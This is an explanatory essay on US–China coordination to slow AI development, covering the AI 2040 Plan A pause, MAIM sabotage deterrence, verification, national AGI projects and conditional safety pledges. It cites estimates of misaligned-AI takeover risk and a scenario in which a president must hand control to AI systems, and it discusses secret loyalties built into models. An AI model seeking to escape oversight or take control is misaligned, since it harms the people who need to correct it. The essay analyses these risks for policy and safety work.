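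A commenter on Mowshowitz's article, speaking for the group's modellers, gave a covert project about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040, and gave the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or becoming significantly weaker. So even the deal's designers worry more about open collapse than about successful secret cheating. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan does not establish why either country would keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

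### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Gan offers the game as a test that Plan A must pass. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, although the dates do not apply directly because Gan's pause starts with less capable AI. In Plan A's favour, compute would grow more slowly, by a factor of 3 to 30 over the five years according to the group's own figures, compared with about 1,000 at the rate Gan assumes.

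But Plan A would make the rivals more alike. Publishing all algorithms would remove most of the American lead in methods, and by 2040 China would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent. The response window would then depend on how quickly a breakout could become decisive. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the group's estimate that, without a slowdown, AI would go from top-expert level to superintelligence in two months. With a two-month window and Gan's payoffs, an agreement would be possible only if monitoring cost less than about 30 percent of the baseline.

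The window might be even shorter because Plan A allows so much compute, a problem Tom Davidson raises in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. At that rate, one that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use every algorithm that the others had published but agreed not to run.

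At that speed, restarting development would be too slow a response, so Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running.

Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheat could have copied its models elsewhere. A delay of days in destroying the data centres could be just as harmful. He worries most that leaders might not give the order. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could here stop a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Under Plan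 A, the threat also extends to chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of both economies.

One of Davidson's suggested fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could start a war. It would also contradict the agreement Bessent described in November, that people should be involved in any major military operation. The closest precedent may be the Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a step towards automating nuclear launches.

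Davidson leans towards limiting the chip supply first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, freezing compute would stop the response window from shrinking. It is also easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to destroy them. But better software can leak to secret projects, and more capable models that run on few chips may be harder to understand than large ones that reason in plain language. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting compute could address Davidson's concern and would be easier to enforce.

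Some people would rather stop development altogether, an option the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The group would prefer Plan S if a deal was likely to last and more capable AI did not help much with safety. It chose Plan A because it thinks a complete shutdown could collapse within about a decade and lead to another race.

### Deterrence without an agreement

The main alternative is to skip the agreement and rely on threats. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described earlier, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. They could start with spying, move on to secretly corrupting training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state would hold back from making such a bid because it expected its rivals to sabotage it. Unlike Plan A, MAIM requires no inspectors or data centres abroad.

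Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* describes three main criticisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

- **Detection.** A missile launch is obvious, while an AI breakthrough may look like ordinary work in a data centre. A rival that noticed too late would have nothing left to prevent. One that misread the signs might attack a harmless project.
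- **Red lines.** Deterrence works best when everyone knows which action will bring a response. AI usually improves in small steps, and no single step clearly deserves an attack.
- **Escalation.** A government might treat the bombing of a data centre on its territory as the start of a war. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that MAIM describes the situation AI powers are already in, because they can sabotage each other's projects and have reason to do so. Its supporters also see it as a starting point for cooperation and verification. The argument that MAIM already exists is strongest for cyberattacks, which states already use against each other. But the ability to sabotage a rival does not make the rival expect an attack, and neither the US nor China has said what would provoke one.

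Supporters of MAIM have better answers to some objections than to others. Spies may provide enough warning, particularly while AI companies have weak security. Two governments could also agree on a red line, such as fully automated AI research, and start with limited sabotage rather than bombing. However, Rendall and colleagues warn that one side's cyberattacks might already have compromised the other without its knowledge. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win. MAIM also can't stop a project that no rival detects, and a frightened government might prefer a fast, hidden programme to a slow, visible one.

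The threat of sabotage might be more useful as support for an agreement. In Gan's example, a side caught cheating still receives a payoff of 1 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced that payoff to 0, the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and cooperation could last until about month 30. This calculation generously assumes that sabotage always succeeds and does not lead to war.

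### Third parties

An agreement between two governments can fail because of a third. Davidson asks what would happen under Plan A if Europe caught up. Some of Europe's data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within China's, so the United States would depend on China to destroy part of Europe's compute. China and Europe might also break the agreement together, and the United States could not stop both.

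Under Plan A, other countries could join later and would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but little say over the rules. Astral Codex Ten expects the countries that make chips to obey the United States and China. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could use the chip supply as leverage, and would have little reason to enforce a bargain that gave them only a minor role. A forum proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, would instead combine an international organisation that controlled compute with a multi-country version of MAIM. This would give smaller countries more influence, but would also increase the number of countries that could mistakenly order an attack.

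### Who decides that a country has cheated?

In Gan's game, inspectors' findings are always true and public, but real evidence would often be ambiguous, and the accused government would dispute it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a six-year dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because one illegal radar did not put the United States in immediate danger, but in Gan's example, a government would have only months to respond.

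*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan is only half of an agreement because it explains in detail how governments would monitor compute but not how they would make decisions together. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about whether a new training method was safe, they would need a rule for who prevailed. If both had to agree, either could keep development paused, and a government that wanted to move faster would have a reason to leave the agreement.

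Negotiators could agree in advance that an unexplained loss of monitoring at a large data centre would let the other side demand that the owner switch it off within hours. If the owner refused, the other side could restart its own development without proving what the chips were doing. A less serious breach, such as a late declaration, could lead to more inspections. In Gan's game, the only response to a violation is to abandon the pause. These steps would give governments options between that and ignoring the violation.

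### How should a pause end?

Development could restart because someone cheated, a government withdrew, the agreed time had passed, or researchers had shown that it was safe to continue. The last reason best fits the purpose of a pause, but it requires a safety test that both countries accept. Without one, the country that expected to gain more from a race could claim that it was safe to continue while the other denied it.

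A fixed end date is simpler and can discourage cheating. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower six months behind cannot overtake the leader during a pause of just under 12 months, even if nobody detects its breakout. The countries could then renew the pause, but each renewal would have to be shorter as compute grew. Based on Gan's catch-up times, the first renewal could last about eight and a half months and the second about six and a half.

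Before each renewal, the United States, as the leader, would also have to confirm that China had not secretly advanced. Short pauses would not protect China from American cheating, so China would still need inspections in American data centres.

Withdrawal is harder to plan for. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty both let a country leave after six months' notice. An AI agreement could keep its limits and inspections in force during the notice period, so that the country leaving would not get a head start. A government intent on winning might ignore this rule, but breaking it would at least warn the other side.

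A failed pause can leave the world worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown might use up the political will for a later pause, waste a country's lead, or leave more compute available for a faster and more dangerous race. It still says that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none. Limits on chip production would reduce the compute available for such a race if they stayed in force after the rest of the agreement collapsed, and they would be easiest to negotiate before the extra chips existed.

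## How far should plans for AGI safety rely on governments and rival developers?

Developers have to make safety plans now, before anyone knows whether the United States and China will agree to slow down. The amount of help they expect from others partly determines how many people a company puts on safety work, which research a funder pays for, and which powers an official asks for.

Even supporters of an agreement to slow down think one is unlikely. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports that five of Plan A's authors gave the plan, a proposal for a verified slowdown until 2040, a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. All five considered a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent.

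### Coordination is essential

Some researchers think no plan is acceptable without coordination. Aaron Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call an internationally agreed halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk that misaligned AI takes over. The best support for their position is the race model described earlier, in which one careful company can't make the race safe.

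People can favor relying on coordination without thinking it is likely. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the big developers carry on, and concluded that most effort should go into having a good plan ready in case the political will to slow down suddenly appears. This makes sense for someone that pessimistic, because making a race slightly safer would hardly help.

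AI companies hold a milder version of this view. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or special interest group. OpenAI continues to build AI while it waits for those processes to produce a decision, whereas Scher and colleagues want developers to stop.

### Coordination is welcome but unlikely

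Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. In *Ten people on the inside*, he imagines a company that only claims to take the danger seriously but employs ten people who do. They might get 3 percent of the company's computing power, and they could introduce only measures that used few resources and didn't hinder their colleagues.

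Shlegeris finds this situation "scarily plausible" and thinks good planning could improve it substantially. A plan that needs a treaty would be useless to those ten people. Some commenters thought even this scenario was too hopeful. One estimated that the ten would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power and said almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's work harder.

Governments' response to Amodei's September essay strengthened the case for planning without them. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compared the split between frightened companies and fearless governments to Robert Oppenheimer's dispute with President Truman over the atomic bomb, and concluded that the slowdown wouldn't happen.

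### Government involvement may make things worse

A government that can slow AI down can also use it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for warning that AI could bring drone swarms, mass propaganda and total surveillance, yet arguing that his company must help the US government to stay ahead of China. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

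This position is strongest where the government's own aims conflict with caution. Armed forces want capable systems, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may punish a company for limiting how the government uses its systems. It is a weaker argument for leaving companies alone, because their executives would then hold the same power with less public control.

The three positions are partly compatible. Someone could believe that a race is unacceptably dangerous, that governments probably won't stop it, and that the current US government would misuse any new powers. That person would still have to decide what to work on for the next year.

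### How should a plan change with the help available?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, which make a strong international agreement | Perhaps 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years |
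| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | Part of a lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | Some 10 to 30 people inside a company that does not take the risk seriously | Almost none |

With ten years, researchers could try several approaches and discard those that failed. Under Plan B, protecting models from theft would be especially important. A company following Plan C would have to decide when to use its few months, since it could use them only once. Under Plan D, staff would have to choose measures the company had no reason to remove.

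Overestimating how much governments and rival developers will help is usually a worse mistake than underestimating it. A ten-year research programme might produce nothing useful in its first six months, while a safeguard that needs few resources and was designed for Plan D would still be useful during a ten-year slowdown.

The work outsiders should do would also depend on whether one company is clearly ahead. Shlegeris suggests that if an irresponsible company is, more responsible companies should concentrate on safety research that the leader can easily adopt, perhaps even before reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are level, safety staff at the irresponsible ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research that benefits everyone to staff elsewhere. A funder could support both kinds of work without knowing which company will lead.

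*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, labels its plans with similar letters, though its Plan B involves sabotaging China's AI programme. The authors disagree about how much a company could achieve under Plan C. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent in a race and 20 percent if the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. On those figures, persuading one company to do this would more than halve the risk.

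Daniel Kokotajlo estimates the risk at about 90 percent for the race and 70 percent for the careful leader. None of the authors puts the risk under Plan A above 30 percent, so Kokotajlo expects an international agreement to reduce it by at least another 40 percentage points. These figures are rough guesses, but they suggest that people's views on coordination depend partly on how hard they think AI is to align. Someone who expects a few months of careful work to help a lot sees less need for a treaty.

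### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a developer might gain by preparing for coordination to fail. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that coordination has a 0.2 probability of arriving in time. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If it doesn't, the risk is 15 percent if the developer has prepared to manage without it and 30 percent if the developer has not. The total risk is then:

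- 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25% for a developer that relies on coordination
- 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13% for a developer that also prepares.

The developer that prepares still benefits from work on coordination. Raising the probability of coordination from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower its total risk by one percentage point, to 12 percent. Better preparation would have to cut the 15 percent risk it faces when coordination fails by 1.25 points to achieve the same reduction, because preparation helps only in those 80 percent of cases.

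If *p* is the probability of coordination, *c* is the risk with it, and *b* is the risk without it for a developer that has prepared, then raising *p* by 0.1 reduces the overall risk as much as cutting *b* by 0.1 × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*). The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Total risk if prepared | Fall in total risk if *p* rises by 0.1 | Cut in *b* with the same effect |
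|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1 point | 1.25 points |
| Coordination has a probability of 0.5 | 10% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Coordination has a probability of 0.05 | 14.5% | 1 point | 1.05 points |
| Preparation works badly (*b* = 25%) | 21% | 2 points | 2.5 points |
| Preparation works very well (*b* = 8%) | 7.4% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Coordination helps less (*c* = 12%) | 14.4% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

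Work on coordination is most valuable when a developer can do little alone and an agreement would make a large difference. This doesn't account for how hard each improvement would be. A company can probably do more to improve its own safeguards than to improve relations between Washington and Beijing, while the reverse is true for a diplomat.

Preparing might also make coordination less likely, for instance if governments saw it and decided that the companies had the problem under control. With the numbers in this example, preparing would still be the right choice. Even if it eliminated any chance of coordination, the total risk would be 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for relying on coordination. Relying on coordination would be better only if it had a more than 60 percent chance of happening and preparing eliminated that chance.

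The most generous assumption is that one developer's preparation halves the risk to the whole world. If several careless rivals were also close to AGI, that preparation might lower the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. The total risk would then be 22.6 percent, and raising the probability of coordination by 0.1 would reduce it by 2.2 percentage points. So the case that coordination is essential is stronger when more developers are near the frontier.

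### Promises that never take effect

A developer can promise to slow down if its rivals do, knowing that at least one of them will refuse. In June 2026 the blogger behind Tech Trenches said that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept". The safety policies described earlier contain similar conditions.

A company may abandon an unconditional promise of restraint as soon as it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February. A conditional promise also gives rivals some of the assurance they need in a stag hunt that their own restraint would not be wasted. But if two companies each wait for the other to hold back first, neither will, so the promise must specify what triggers it.

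### Coordination as an excuse

A company might postpone expensive safety work until a slowdown gives it more time, and officials might postpone domestic rules until China agrees to match them. The Plan C scenario in *AI 2040* illustrates how this could happen. As Hamamoto describes it, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. The talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company reluctantly pauses when it is about to fully automate AI research, but its competitors catch up, China narrows the gap, and the company soon resumes.

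A developer that asks governments for help can still act before the help arrives. Anthropic had already postponed a training run when Amodei published his outline for a law. The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind about the order of events. *AI 2040* has an international agreement coming before serious domestic regulation, but a month later its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have less to copy.

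A company is making an excuse if it blames a lack of coordination for neglecting safety measures that don't depend on rivals, such as better protection against theft.

One danger of planning to manage without help from governments or rivals is that people who spend years reducing a risk from 30 percent to 15 percent may begin to think 15 percent is acceptable, though few would accept it from any other industry. A developer can reduce this danger by publishing its estimate of the remaining risk and saying plainly that its plan is a fallback in case coordination fails.

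### A national project

Asking the government for help could end with the government taking over. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* argues that politicians will compete to offer the simplest answer to an unpopular industry, and that a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations provide the legal authority. That is doubtful, because the act mainly lets the president prioritise government orders and allocate scarce supplies, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A complete takeover would probably need a new law, though a government could gain a lot of control through contracts alone.

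A national project could make the international race worse. In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the president merges the main American companies' staff, algorithms and computing power into one project under his control. Other countries ask how they can check what it is doing and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must either hand control to the AI systems or risk a war.

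Supporters can reply that a single project would have no domestic competitors, so it could use the whole national lead for safety work. Eli Lifland's estimates give this some support. He gives Plan B a 50 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it includes physical attacks on China's programme, compared with 25 percent for a race and 72 percent for Plan A. But the authors think Plan B carries a high risk of war, and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

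*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests ways to make a national project safer. The project's own auditors would work alongside ordinary government oversight. A team independent of the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A geopolitics division would prepare for military threats, stolen models and attempts by insiders to seize power, and another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement. These measures would help only if the project's leaders were willing to act on bad news. Most would also do little to reassure China, which could not see whether they worked.

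Sharing the project with allies is another option. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States, that could carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The plan would spread control more widely than a purely American project would, but China would probably still see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

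A government can slow AI development without owning it, just as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without running an airline. Officials who only set limits would also have less of their own prestige invested in winning the race.

### Who would hold the power?

A slowdown could concentrate power even if companies stayed private. Strict licensing might leave only a few developers at the frontier, and officials would decide which could continue. If those officials could also use the best models, they might keep capabilities that they denied to everyone else.

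Racing doesn't avoid this danger, because the winner might seize power, as Katzke and Futerman warn. *AI 2040* raises the same concern. In response, its Plan A calls for publishing almost all AI research and spreading advanced AI among dozens of companies. Outsiders could then see how developers trained each model, which would make it harder to build in a secret loyalty to one person.

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether to restrict the publication of new methods. A pessimistic commenter favored restriction because a very efficient method might let almost anyone build superintelligence. Another raised the possibility that only the American and Chinese governments would know the method, in which case each might secretly run its own superintelligence. The better choice depends on whether one is more afraid of those two governments having this power alone or of many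 others having it too.

Dividing the government's powers would help, but it wouldn't settle that argument. One agency could have the right to stop a training run but not to use the model. Its orders could expire after a fixed time unless a court or Congress renewed them. The agency could still make mistakes, but it would have less to gain from abusing its position.

### Writing a conditional pledge

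Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Governments would then know that Anthropic would support such a pause if he said yes, or that competition was not his only reason for continuing if he said no.

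A more useful pledge would specify when it took effect and what happened next. An invented example might read:

- **Trigger:** two independent evaluators find that AI systems can do most of a developer's research without supervision.
- **Membership:** at least four of the five largest developers have signed.
- **Action:** each signatory cuts research on new capabilities to 10 percent of its computing power.
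- **Checking:** embedded evaluators see how each company uses its chips.
- **End:** the limit expires after six months unless the signatories renew it.

The action resembles one Kokotajlo recommended to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He cited estimates that leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and argued that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably. The companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

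The number of companies that must sign greatly affects whether an agreement takes effect. If each of five companies has an 80 percent chance of signing, and their decisions are independent, all five will sign only 33 percent of the time, but at least four will sign 74 percent of the time. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, so one reluctant country could not hold up the rest. But under a four-company rule, the fifth company could keep racing, so the rule works best if that company is well behind.

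A pledge could also cover what happens when one developer is far ahead. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggests that companies need a way to prove their lead without revealing how they got it, and enforceable promises to give way to the leader under stated conditions. OpenAI's old assist clause had a possible trigger but no outside judge or penalty. Companies would need legal advice before signing such a pledge together because of antitrust law. A regulator could avoid part of that problem by writing the terms itself.

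### Preparing for both outcomes

Some preparations are useful whether or not coordination happens. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They argue that some policies could reduce risk without slowing innovation much. This approach partly addresses the worry about government power, because skilled testers don't need authority over the whole industry. But the need may become clear too late, which is why Barnett wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI before they see definite warning signs.

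The AI Futures Project's proposals for domestic regulation would do more to slow companies. According to Hamamoto, it offers four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers, perhaps 70 percent, and for safety work that outsiders can see, perhaps 25 percent
- a rule that developers may automate AI research only with less capable models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier
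- a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors to enforce it.

The minimum share for safety looks useful because it would increase safety research during either a race or a slowdown. The usefulness of the rule about older models depends more on what rivals do. In Gan's simulation, a similar rule raised the world's risk when only one country adopted it.

*We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends combining measures that depend on different conditions, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole plan. If three independent measures each have a 40 percent chance of working, a plan that needs only one of them has a 78 percent chance of success, while a plan that needs all three has a 6 percent chance. Real measures are seldom independent, since a government that refuses to slow AI may also refuse to pay for testing. A funder might therefore want some of the work to take place outside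 that government's control.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Developers and governments could decide in advance what evidence would justify slowing down. They would have less reason to argue for a lenient standard while nobody knows whose model will fail to meet it. Once a model has failed, its developer would have billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to dispute what the result meant.

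The evidence also has to be hard to manipulate. Mowshowitz worries that companies could easily game the risk reports Amodei wants to make compulsory. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. Agreed tests that outsiders choose and run would be harder to game than a company's report on itself.

If the threshold for raising an alarm is too low, false alarms will delay developers by months and governments may stop taking them seriously, but a threshold that is too high may not trigger an alarm until the dangerous model already exists. A graduated response could help, with extra tests after a weak signal and a halt only after a strong one.

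The United States and China could begin this work without agreeing to slow down. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they use their new dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification methods. Each government could start by listing the test results that would alarm it. Results on both lists could become triggers in a later agreement, while results on only one would show negotiators where the governments still disagreed.
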